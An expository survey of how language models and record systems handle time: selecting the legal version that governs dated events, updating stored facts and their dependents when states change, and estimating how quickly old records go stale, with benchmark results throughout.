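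*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a case from Thailand. A woman with social insurance died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section in force, which dated from 1999, did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015. A language model given the current text answered that the sister should get the money, but its answer matched the court's when it was given the 1999 text.

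Cases like this are common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the law of 1 September 2026 and found that 50.7% cited at least one section that had since changed or disappeared, rising to 67.1% for the Supreme Court. They also gave 13 language models the correct section, in either its old or its current text, and graded the answers out of ten, as Thai bar examiners would. With the current text instead of the old, the models scored 0.45 points lower where an amendment had changed the rule, and no lower where it had changed only the wording. Where the section no longer existed, the models had no current text to read and scored 0.79 points lower. These average losses are modest, perhaps because the examiners' scale also gives marks for reasoning, but the sister's whole claim depended on the version. None of the 53 legal benchmarks they audited grades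 whether a model used the right version.

### From the events to the version

Choosing and applying a version takes four steps:

1. Find the date of the event that matters for the legal question.
2. Apply the transitional rule, which determines whether older or newer law governs an event of that date.
3. Retrieve the text of that version.
4. Apply the text to the facts.

In symbols,

v = T(q, e)

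y = R_v(s_d)

Here q is the legal question, e is the list of dated events, and T is the transitional rule, which selects the version v of the law. The date of the decisive event is d, and s_d is the state of the facts on that date. Most legal systems start from non-retroactivity, the principle that a law does not govern events that happened before it took effect. In a simple case, v is therefore the version in force on date d.

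China's Civil Code shows why the first two steps can be difficult. It replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law, on 1 January 2021. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Supreme People's Court's rules for the transition. Under Article 1(2) of those rules, the old law governs a dispute that arises from facts before the Code took effect, unless an exception applies. Under Article 20, if the parties made a contract before that date and continued to perform it afterwards, the Code governs disputes about the later performance.

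Suppose a mill agreed in 2019 to deliver flour to a bakery every month until the end of 2022. In 2023, the bakery sues over a missed delivery in June 2020 and a spoiled one in June 2022. The old Contract Law governs the first claim, and the Code governs the second. A system that chose one version of the law per contract or per lawsuit would get one of the claims wrong. The signing date is the easiest date to find in the file, but it doesn't determine which law governs either claim.

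The exceptions make comparing dates unreliable. The Code can govern earlier facts if it better protects the parties' lawful rights, or if it regulates something the old law didn't. A judge therefore has to read both versions before choosing one. A judge who applies the old law may also cite more specific provisions of the Code in the reasoning, so a citation of the Code doesn't always mean that it governs the case.

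Sometimes the date of the trial matters too. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests models on changes in Korean law, including decisions that strike down a statute as unconstitutional. If the act came before such a decision and the trial after it, the court may have to dismiss the prosecution, which is neither a conviction nor an acquittal. In such cases, the list e has to include the trial as well as the act.

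### The times that a legal record has to store

A database can't supply the right version of a law if it stores only the latest text, and a single start date for each version isn't always enough. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) note in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* that LegalRuleML, a format for writing legal rules that computers can process, has separate fields for when a norm is in force, when it has efficacy and when it applies. Roughly, a norm is in force while it belongs to the valid law. It has efficacy while it can produce legal effects, which may begin later. Its time of application is when the events it covers occur, which may be before or after it enters into force or gains efficacy.

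The council's tax on vacant houses illustrates all three. Suppose an amended bylaw comes into force on 1 January 2027, the council may not charge the new rate until 1 April, and the new rate covers houses standing empty at any time from 1 July 2026. In May 2027 an official assesses two houses. One stood empty in August 2026, so the new bylaw applies, although it was not yet in force then. The other stood empty only in May 2026, so the old bylaw applies, although it is no longer in force. A program that looked up the version in force during each vacancy would get the first house wrong.

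Building such a record takes a lot of work. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used a collection of 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 Thai statute sections. Germany has no official public database of past consolidated statutes in machine-readable form, so researchers there have relied on a private website. Language models cannot yet safely replace an editor. In earlier work that Shah and colleagues cite, models that rewrote statutes from amending instructions produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

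### Filtering German law by date

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured how much a dated collection helps. A language model wrote 697 questions about changes in six German statutes, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. They rejected questions for which both versions gave the same result, among others. The accepted questions fall into three groups:

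- 115 depend on an amendment from after 1 November 2024, when the training data of the tested models had already ended. For example, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law has accepted text without a handwritten signature since 1 January 2025.
- 113 depend on an older version of one provision. In March 2017 a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver who seems drunk, although a judge is available. The order is unlawful, because police could not order such samples on their own authority until 24 August 2017.
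- 84 require several provisions, at least one in an older version. An auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, the limit at the time, although the current limit of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

Two models answered the questions on recent amendments, and three others answered the historical questions. Each answered without tools, with web search, and with each of two systems that retrieve statutes from the dated collection. In both systems, the model names the statute that applies. The system uses a text pattern to extract the date from the question and excludes every version that was not in force then. The first system then finds the six passages most similar to the question and supplies the full sections that contain them. The second has the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents.

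Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome.

| Questions | Model | No tools | Web search | Dated law, by similarity | Dated law, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Recent amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
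| One older provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| One older provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| One older provision | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 44.2 |
| Several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Several provisions | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |

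Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so the first column overstates how well the models perform. Without tools, ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right on 40% of the recent amendments, but its legal reasoning was fully correct on none of them. With the dated collection, its reasoning was fully correct on about half. The collection also raised the share of answers that used exactly the right version of the law from 13.9% to about 74%, compared with 16.5% for web search.

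The two ways of searching the dated collection gave similar results, so filtering by date probably mattered more than the search method. When Prior and colleagues tested some of the questions without the filter, accuracy fell substantially. Even with the right text, DeepSeek v3.2 got at least half of the historical questions wrong or nearly wrong, and ChatGPT-5.2, which was told to decline if the information was insufficient, declined up to 20 of the 84 questions about several provisions.

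Prior and colleagues split the historical questions at October 2014. Models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the later questions than on the earlier ones. A plausible reason is that search engines mostly return current statutes. In the other settings the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives little evidence that the models themselves are biased towards recent law.

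The benchmark makes step 1 unusually easy because each question states the date of the events. The question about the tenant contains two dates, 10 February for the landlord's notice and 20 February for the email, but both fall after the amendment, so either leads to the right version. If the notice had arrived on 20 December 2024 and the tenant had replied on 5 January 2025, the system would have had to use the date of the reply. A text pattern can't determine which date applies or apply the exceptions in the Chinese rules.

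### Which step fails

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these steps separately, with nine tasks on Chinese law and eight models. The models were good at working out when things happened. With step-by-step reasoning on, GPT-5.4 correctly counted the days between two events in a case 98.0% of the time and put four events in the right order 98.2% of the time. But it correctly named the version of a statute in force on a given date only 58.6% of the time, and the best result of any model was 60.6%.

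In 85% of the errors on that task, the model named the right statute but gave a wrong version label or none. GPT-5.4 without reasoning mostly left the label out, while LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal texts, mostly invented one. With reasoning, each model made more of the other's mistake, so the problem remained. The models failed to remember the versions, and a table of versions would prevent most of these errors. Models did far better when they only had to say whether a named version was in force on a given date. Gemini-3-Flash got 92.9% of those questions right, compared with about half for guessing.

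Applying time limits to a case was harder than counting days. GPT-5.4 with reasoning correctly answered 69.4% of questions about whether a legal right had lapsed. These questions require identifying which period applies and which event starts it, as well as doing the arithmetic.

The most direct test of choosing a version comes from Huang and colleagues. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which cite the Civil Code and half the laws it replaced. A model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that apply. Its score is the number of provisions it named in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court selected. The researchers then repeated the old-law cases with a short reminder to consider the timing of events and retroactivity, which did not state any rule for choosing a version.

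| Model, with reasoning | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 23.7% | 41.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3% | 13.5% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8% | 2.8% | 38.6% |

In 69% to 94% of their errors, nine models cited the Code where an older law governed. The same models identified which statute a provision came from in 88% to 100% of 50 questions and correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions about the transitional rules. So they had most of the necessary knowledge but often didn't use it unless the prompt drew attention to dates.

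Huang and colleagues tested the reminder only on old-law cases, where anything that makes a model cite older law more often will raise the score. Their results for newer models suggest that this matters. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to a medium amount, its score rose from 12.4% to 41.0% on old-law cases but fell from 78.8% to 68.2% on new-law cases. Part of the gain on old-law cases may therefore come from a general shift towards older law rather than better judgment about which law governs. Even so, 41.0% was the best old-law score of any newer model they tested.

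Models don't need to remember the law in the Korean benchmark, because each question describes how the law changed and asks which combination of dates would lead to the same outcome as a given case. Random guessing would get 25% right. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 5.3% right when the earlier norm governed and 60.0% when the later one did. With high reasoning, it got 49.3% and 76.7%. In the Chinese test without a reminder, more reasoning rarely helped. A possible explanation for both results is that reasoning helps once the model treats the date as part of the problem, which the Korean questions force it to do.

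A model can also fail at the last step. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether five systems that predict court judgments adapt when a statute changes. They divided articles of law into parts, such as the offender, the conditions and the sentence, and defined 31 types of revision. A new provision has no decided cases to supply correct answers, so they checked whether predictions changed as the revision implied. For example, if a revision adds a condition for guilt that the accused doesn't meet, a system that predicted guilt should no longer do so.

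The systems were reliable when the outcome should stay the same and struggled when it should change. Han and colleagues found that language models adapted better than the other systems only to changes in sentencing. All the systems did worse when a change was implicit in the wording, which suggests that they may match keywords instead of interpreting the revised article. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for Taiwanese law, attributes the failures to outdated legal concepts from training.

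Models in these studies apply superseded law to recent German cases and the new Civil Code to old Chinese ones. Both errors could come from a preference for whichever version fills most of the training text. A preference for recent law would explain only the Chinese errors. The Code had been in force for years before developers trained the models in the Chinese test, whereas the latest German amendments came after the training data ended. None of these studies directly tested whether the training text explains the errors.

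### Checking whether a source has been replaced

Developers sometimes use a second model to judge whether the documents cited in an answer were still current on the date in question. This judge often receives a record of which document replaced which, but such records usually have gaps. Shah and colleagues tested what a judge can verify with an incomplete record. They used internet technical standards, known as RFCs, because the publisher keeps an exact list of replacements.

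For each of 48 replacements, they wrote one answer that wrongly cited the replaced document, one that correctly cited the new document, and one that correctly cited the replaced document for a date before the replacement. Another 48 correct answers each cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. A wrong citation counted as caught only if the judge rejected it because the document had been replaced.

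With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong citations, but a program that looked up each document would have caught all of them. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record with gaps | Same record, marked unverified | Same record, with a warning about gaps |
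|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and in 75 of the 77 misses the judge raised no objection of any kind. A second random choice of deletions gave the same pattern. Changing "in force" to the accurate wording "no replacement recorded" hardly helped. A judge with a record therefore mostly checks that the answer agrees with the record, so a developer has to check separately whether the record is complete.

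Warning the judges about gaps in the record worked for three of the four, but it also brought back false alarms. With no record, the judges wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 documents that a newer one had only updated. A correct record reduced this to zero for three judges and four for Claude Opus 4.5. With the warning, the false alarms of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 returned to the level they had with no record. These two judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

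The judges rarely objected to an old document when the question concerned a date before its replacement, so they compared dates. But they only had to decide whether the document had been replaced by that date. In the flour case, the old Contract Law still governed the missing delivery even though it had been replaced by the time of the lawsuit. A judge that checked the law's status on the date of the lawsuit would wrongly reject it.

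Without a record, the judges also seem to have relied on how similar the two documents looked. When the titles were nearly identical, they caught 29 to 33 of the 33 replacements. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 7 and Gemma 4 26B caught 2. A contract amendment may share neither title nor wording with the agreement it changes, so judges given only the texts would probably miss more replacements among contracts than among internet standards.

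## Keeping the record of an entity's state up to date

Legislatures publish amendments, but usually nobody announces it when soldiers leave a school or a family leaves a house. Whoever keeps the record has to work out from scattered reports which entries are no longer true. A council that uses the current version of its bylaw will still tax the wrong houses if its register is out of date.

### From a report to a corrected entry

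Suppose the council's register has shown a family living at 8 Mill Lane since March 2026. On Friday 30 October a neighbour phones to say that the family at number 8 moved out last Saturday. The clerk has five things to do:

1. Identify the entity, by finding out which street the neighbour means.
2. Extract the change. The report is about who lives in the house, and the change happened on 24 October, not on the day of the call.
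3. Close the old fact's interval. "The family lives at 8 Mill Lane" now has a valid time that ends on 24 October, and the entry stays in the register.
4. Open a new fact, which covers only what the report supports. The family no longer lives there, but the neighbour didn't say that the house is empty.
5. Revise every conclusion that depended on the old fact.

Programs often fail to identify which entity a statement is about. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 468 facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A program that overwrote an old statement whenever a new one contained the same full name returned the current fact first for 97.2% of questions. When the later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9%. Matching short forms to a list of full names by their shared letter groups raised it to 71.4%.

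The opposite mistake is to merge two different entities. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two fictitious companies, Zephyron Cloud Solutions and Zephyron Cloud Systems, with revenues of $5.1 billion and $18 million. The paper's system links similar names but never merges them, because a duplicate is easier to repair than two mixed histories. Even an accurate report can't correct the record unless it is linked to an entry.

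The clerk must also decide what kind of change the report describes. If the neighbour says that the family only ever stored furniture at number 8, the old entry was wrong from the start, like the birth year in the bus company's records, and the clerk has to correct it back to March. If the family has two homes, both addresses are right. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes replacement, correction and coexistence, and warns against always letting the newest statement replace the older one.

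### Facts that last until something ends them

The clerk does not have to confirm every morning that the family still lives in the house. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot gave this habit a logical form in 1986 with the event calculus, in which an event can start a fact or end it, and the fact holds in between. In a simplified later notation, with f for the fact and e for an event:

HoldsAt(f, t) ← Happens(e, t₀) ∧ Initiates(e, f) ∧ t₀ < t ∧ ¬Clipped(t₀, f, t)

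Clipped(t₀, f, t) ← Happens(e′, t₁) ∧ Terminates(e′, f) ∧ t₀ < t₁ < t

The arrow means "if". The first line makes f true at time t if some earlier event started it and nothing has "clipped" it since. Under the second line, f is clipped if an event between its start and t ends it. The family's arrival in March starts the fact "the family lives at 8 Mill Lane", and its departure on 24 October ends it. Once the clerk has entered the departure, the rules give "yes" for June and "no" for 27 October.

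The symbol ¬ here means that a program treats "not clipped" as true whenever it can't find an event that ended the fact. Nobody had reported the move by 29 October, so the register still implied that the family lived at number 8. If the neighbour had never phoned, it would imply the same in 2040, because the event calculus has no built-in limit on how long to trust a fact without news.

Conclusions of this kind are defeasible, meaning that new evidence can overturn them even if everything they rested on remains true. A mathematical theorem, by contrast, still follows when premises are added. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of reason for withdrawing a defeasible conclusion, which he called rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Suppose an inspector concludes that number 8 is occupied because a light comes on every evening. If a neighbour says she watched the family leave,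 the inspector has a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the house is empty. If she says only that the light is on a timer, the inspector has an undercutting defeater. The light no longer shows that anyone is home, but the timer is no reason to think the house is empty, so the right entry is "unknown".

A register that has room only for "occupied" and "vacant" can't store that result.

### What "the family moved out" changes

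By October, the council has stored several conclusions about the family.

| Stored conclusion or plan | What supports it | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| The house is occupied, so no extra tax is due | The family living there | Unknown until somebody checks for new residents |
| The family's two parking permits are valid | The family living there | Withdraw from 24 October |
| Letters to the family go to 8 Mill Lane | The family living there | Withdraw, with the new address unknown |
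| The son has a place at the local school | His address, and the school's own roll | Keep while the roll lists him |
| The mother will go on volunteering at the library | Partly that she lives nearby | Mark as uncertain |
| The family needs letters in large print | Its own request | Keep |
| No extra tax was due from March to 24 October | The family living there at the time | Keep as history |
| A nurse will visit the family on 4 November | The address | Stop the visit and find the new address |

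None of these entries contradicts the neighbour's report in the database sense. *TOKI* (2026), a proposal for storing an AI agent's memory, defines a contradiction as two facts that give different values for the same property of the same subject, at a time when both are supposed to hold. "The permits are valid" and "the family has moved out" are about different properties. A system that checks only for contradictions would close the entry for the address and leave the permits, the letters and the nurse's visit unchanged. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), existing memory systems work this way. Even Zep, whose mechanism the paper rates the strongest, ends one fact at a time without re-examining the facts that depended on it.

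Programs that can do better existed before the event calculus. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 recorded the reasons for each belief and retracted the belief when those reasons failed. But Doyle's program had to be given the dependencies, and people rarely mention them in conversation. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which tries to infer them. For each pair of facts that might be connected, a language model judges whether the second would still hold if the first failed and everything else stayed the same. The dependency is strict if the second fact would no longer hold, and weak if it would only lose some of its support. When the first fact ends, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent conclusion only if nothing else supports it, and marks a weakly dependent one as uncertain. Under this rule, the son's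 school place stays in the record because the roll supports it.

### How language models track state

A language model reading a long file could in principle track changes sentence by sentence, without keeping a separate record. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues reported that they could read the states of entities from a model's internal activity, but Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster showed in 2023 that most of that accuracy came from trivial cases. Their own test used text that described objects in numbered boxes and then described the objects being moved. Models trained only on text failed it, including one with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which was also trained on code, was the first to show the ability.

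The artificial format seems to have been part of the difficulty. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. People asked to name an object's final location were right 87.2% of the time in the simplest stories and 65.0% in the most complex ones they read. Two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed close to 100% throughout. A model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people when it had to choose between two endings.

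A model can answer correctly without having kept a running record. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained simple classifiers to read the contents of the boxes from a model's activity at the end of the text. The classifiers were right almost 90% of the time about the box that the question named, but their accuracy stayed below 30% for the locations of all the objects mentioned. The models apparently gathered the relevant sentences only when the question made clear which box mattered.

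With this shortcut, when a sentence removed an object from a box, the models marked the object as removed without properly tying the mark to that box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that removing a pill from Box 0 could make a model omit an identical pill in Box 3. That happened in 56% of tests with CodeLlama-13B and 27% with Llama-3.1-70B. A test with only one object of each kind would not have exposed the problem. By analogy, a report that soldiers had left one school might lead such a model to omit soldiers who were still in another. These are old models, and Tang and colleagues expect step-by-step reasoning to help.

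### The STALE benchmark

In the box tests, the text states every change, but people talking to an assistant seldom do that. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a later remark makes an earlier fact obsolete without mentioning it. Its 400 scenarios, which human experts reviewed and edited, cover more than 100 everyday topics. Each scenario places two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

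Half the scenarios involve a conflict over a single attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change to one attribute requires a change to another. A user who cycles to work every day might break a leg, which temporarily invalidates the stored commute even though the user doesn't mention cycling.

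Each scenario comes with three questions, 1,200 in all:

- State resolution tests whether the model notices that a belief is outdated, as in "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- Premise resistance tests whether it rejects a request that assumes the old state, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day".
- Implicit policy adaptation tests whether it acts on the new state without a hint, for example when the user wants a commute plan for the week.

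Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for conflicts about one attribute and the second is for changes that have to spread.

| System | Notices | Rejects the premise | Acts on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
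| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered that the user had stopped cycling, but it went along with most requests that assumed the user still cycled. Chao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with five existing memory systems. LightMem raised its overall score, and the other four lowered it.

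The main obstacle was updating old entries, not retrieving new evidence. LightMem, the best of the five, found the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. Even when it had that evidence, it failed 99% of the false-premise questions. Earlier, as new conversations came in, LightMem had often retrieved the old entry alongside the new one but classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory with equal status.

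CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, resolves the conflict when the new evidence arrives. It sorts facts into fixed slots, such as health or daily routine. For each new fact, it searches the same slot and any others that the change might affect. A language model then decides whether to keep each old fact there, mark it as stale, replace it with a new value or mark it as unknown. Answers may rely only on facts that are still active. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. All three kinds of question improved, but more than four-fifths of the gain came from the first two. Without any memory system, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at acting on the new state. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps.

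Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that relentless dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. Chao and colleagues treat this as ending the belief that the user lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday, so "unknown" seems a more defensible entry than "moved".

### When one change should alter several facts

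*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on AI agents that carry information from one session to the next. It found more research on accumulating and retrieving that information than on correcting or withdrawing it. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from May 2026, tested six memory systems, all running on the small model GPT-4.1-mini. On Cascade and Absence, two tasks involving facts that depend on other facts, the systems' average scores were 3% and 1%.

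In both tasks, one fact depends on another. In Cascade, the user has also said how the dependent fact should change if the other does, for instance that a diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean switching to a certain medicine. When the user later reports the diagnosis, the system has to name the new medicine. In Absence, the user has said that the dependent fact would change but not to what, so the correct answer is that the new value is unknown. Similarly, if the council's file says to send letters to the grandmother's flat should the family leave, her address is now correct. Without that instruction, the correct address is unknown. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) describes Cascade as executing an update rule and Absence as withholding an unsupported value.

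To get credit, a system had to answer correctly both before and after the change, which excludes systems that never stored the fact. The scores are low for two reasons. Some systems retrieved the rule and the old value but not the report of the change. Others retrieved the change too, but the model still gave the old value. When Jung and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 only the relevant facts, it got 91% across all the benchmark's tasks, so the questions are answerable.

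Better prompts, retrieving more passages and removing irrelevant conversation left Cascade scores near zero. The biggest improvement came from having Opus 4.7 maintain the notes in a plain text file, which raised Cascade to 32% and Absence to 59% on a subset of 20 episodes. Opus wrote down what each fact depended on, and when a change arrived, it looked for the dependent entries and rewrote them. This cost about $4.54 per episode instead of $0.07. The same model achieved almost nothing with two other memory systems, Mem0 and Graphiti, because they break conversations into short facts and drop the conditions those facts depend on.

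StateGraph's results also suggest that storing dependencies helps. Wang and colleagues tested how well systems identified the conclusions that a change invalidates. For conclusions one step from the change, StateGraph scored 82.7% and a rebuilt version of CUPMEM scored 75.8%. At three or more steps, the scores were 75.1% and 49.1%. When StateGraph instead marked everything connected to the change as stale, its rate of wrongly withdrawn conclusions rose from 5.2% to 25.0%. In the council's case, such an error would remove the son from the school's list because his family had moved a few streets.

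The exact figures deserve little weight, because Wang and colleagues wrote all 50 cases themselves, only ten involve three or more steps, and their records don't show how many times they ran each test. But the pattern agrees with MEME's.

### Revising when writing or when reading

CUPMEM and StateGraph revise the record when news arrives. The alternative is to store everything and resolve conflicts when somebody asks a question.

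Overwriting works well when a new value simply replaces an old one. *TEPA* (2026) reports that keeping only the latest value gave 89.0% correct answers on a test of plain updates, compared with 58.3% for a memory that only adds entries. Returning old versions lowers accuracy even when the current one comes first. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same top result for every question, one of which also returned outdated versions below it. When the statements had no dates, these outdated versions lowered the accuracy of the two models that read the results by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

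Overwriting also destroys history, and a mistaken overwrite is hard to undo. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a memory that instead records when the old value stopped being true, so it can still name a user's former employer. Ahuja and colleagues' system also keeps every version. When asked a question, it decides whether to answer, point out a change, ask which entity the user means, or decline. It was better than eight other systems at recognising when it shouldn't answer, but slightly worse than the best of them at giving the latest value (90.0% against 97.5%, a difference of three questions out of 40).

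Revising entries at the time of writing wastes more computation if most of them are never needed. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts STALE's spreading changes to a team of agents, one of which leaves and later returns. Checking that agent's memories when it returned gave 58.9% accuracy. CUPMEM reached 80.6% on the same small set, but used four times as many tokens, about two million per episode. In a register that many people consult, the extra computation would help answer many questions, whereas a personal assistant might never need most of the revisions.

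A check when the record is read can also catch errors that correcting the record doesn't prevent. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) examined drafted answers for outdated assumptions. GPT-5.5 found all of them when the question presupposed the old state, but only 38% in open-ended plans, where the assumption usually goes unstated. For example, a plan might list weekend outings in Seattle without mentioning that the user lives there. Sun and He's program therefore starts from the list of changes and checks the draft against each one. It scored 73.6% on the full STALE benchmark, compared with 39.5% for the same drafts unchecked. In its most accurate setting, it also rewrote 80% of answers that had no conflict, mostly to add a needless question. Limiting the program to repairs reduced these rewrites to 3% and lowered the score only to 72.3%.

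A register of buildings should probably combine the two approaches. That means keeping every version, closing intervals and flagging dependent conclusions as reports arrive, and checking the flags before anyone relies on an entry. The last check is easy to leave out. For example, Graphiti marks outdated facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but Murshed found that its default search does not use the marks.

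## When an old judgment must be checked again

Flags on a register help only if somebody reports a change. Even without a report, an entry's age is evidence about whether it is still correct, and a council can work out how strong that evidence is if it knows roughly how often buildings change hands.

### How quickly a record goes out of date

Suppose the register lists a building on Dock Road as vacant, and the council has approved it for demolition. An inspector last looked inside seven years ago. Each year, people move into 5% of the town's vacant buildings. If that rate, λ, is constant and nobody moves out again, the probability that the record still holds after t years is

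p(t) = e^(−λt)

After seven years, the probability that the building is still vacant is e^(−0.35), about 70%. The inspector made no mistake and no later report contradicts the entry, but there is about a 30% chance that somebody is using the building.

People also move out. If occupied buildings become vacant at a rate of μ per year, the formula becomes

p(t) = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] · e^(−(λ + μ)t)

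With μ at 10%, p after seven years is 78% instead of 70%, because some of the buildings that filled up have emptied again. As t grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and p approaches 67%, the long-run share of such buildings that are vacant. By then the old inspection no longer improves the estimate, since the council would also estimate 67% for a building that nobody had inspected.

Opposite entries about the same kind of building can go out of date at very different rates. If each week soldiers leave 10% of the schools they occupy and move into 0.5% of the others, entries marked "occupied" will go out of date much faster than entries marked "unoccupied".

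| Age of the entry | "Soldiers inside" still right | "No soldiers inside" still right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 91% | 99.5% |
| 4 weeks | 67% | 98% |
| 8 weeks | 46% | 97% |
| 26 weeks | 11% | 96% |

An army that rechecked every entry once a month would rely on many wrong entries in the first column, and most of its visits would be to check entries in the second column.

The rates can change. If the town had housed refugees in empty buildings for one of the seven years, and the rate that year had been 40%, the exponent for Dock Road would be 6 × 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.70 and p would be about 50%. So watching events works better than setting a fixed expiry date. When the front reaches a region, yesterday's entries about its schools may need checking before last year's entries about schools elsewhere.

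### How sure the council has to be

The building is still probably vacant, but that doesn't mean the council should demolish it. Let C_w be the cost of wrongly acting, here destroying somebody's home, and C_m the cost of wrongly holding back, here leaving an empty building standing. Demolition has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_w, and waiting has an expected cost of p · C_m. Demolition is the cheaper choice if

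(1 − p) · C_w < p · C_m

which rearranges to

p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

With costs of 99 and 1, the threshold is 99%, so a record that is right with a probability of 70% falls far short.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general rule for two classes and applies it to credit card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses the bank x, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of x. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% sure that the payment is legitimate, but it needs to be 96% sure for a $1,000 payment, so it should refuse some large payments that are very probably legitimate.

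Setting e^(−λt) equal to the threshold gives the age at which a record becomes too old to act on:

t* = ln(1 + C_m/C_w) / λ

For the demolition, t* is 73 days. For a decision where both mistakes are equally bad, such as whether to send a leaflet to the building, it is almost 14 years. So no single expiry date for a register entry will suit everyone who uses the register.

A stored probability also needs correcting when the share of vacant buildings changes. Suppose a program estimated from a photograph that a building was 90% likely to be vacant, at a time when half of all such buildings were vacant. If only 20% are vacant now, the odds of vacancy fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, which is a probability of 69%. Elkan proves that this correction is exact as long as vacant and occupied buildings each look the way they did before. It requires knowing the new share but not retraining the program.

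### What a check is worth

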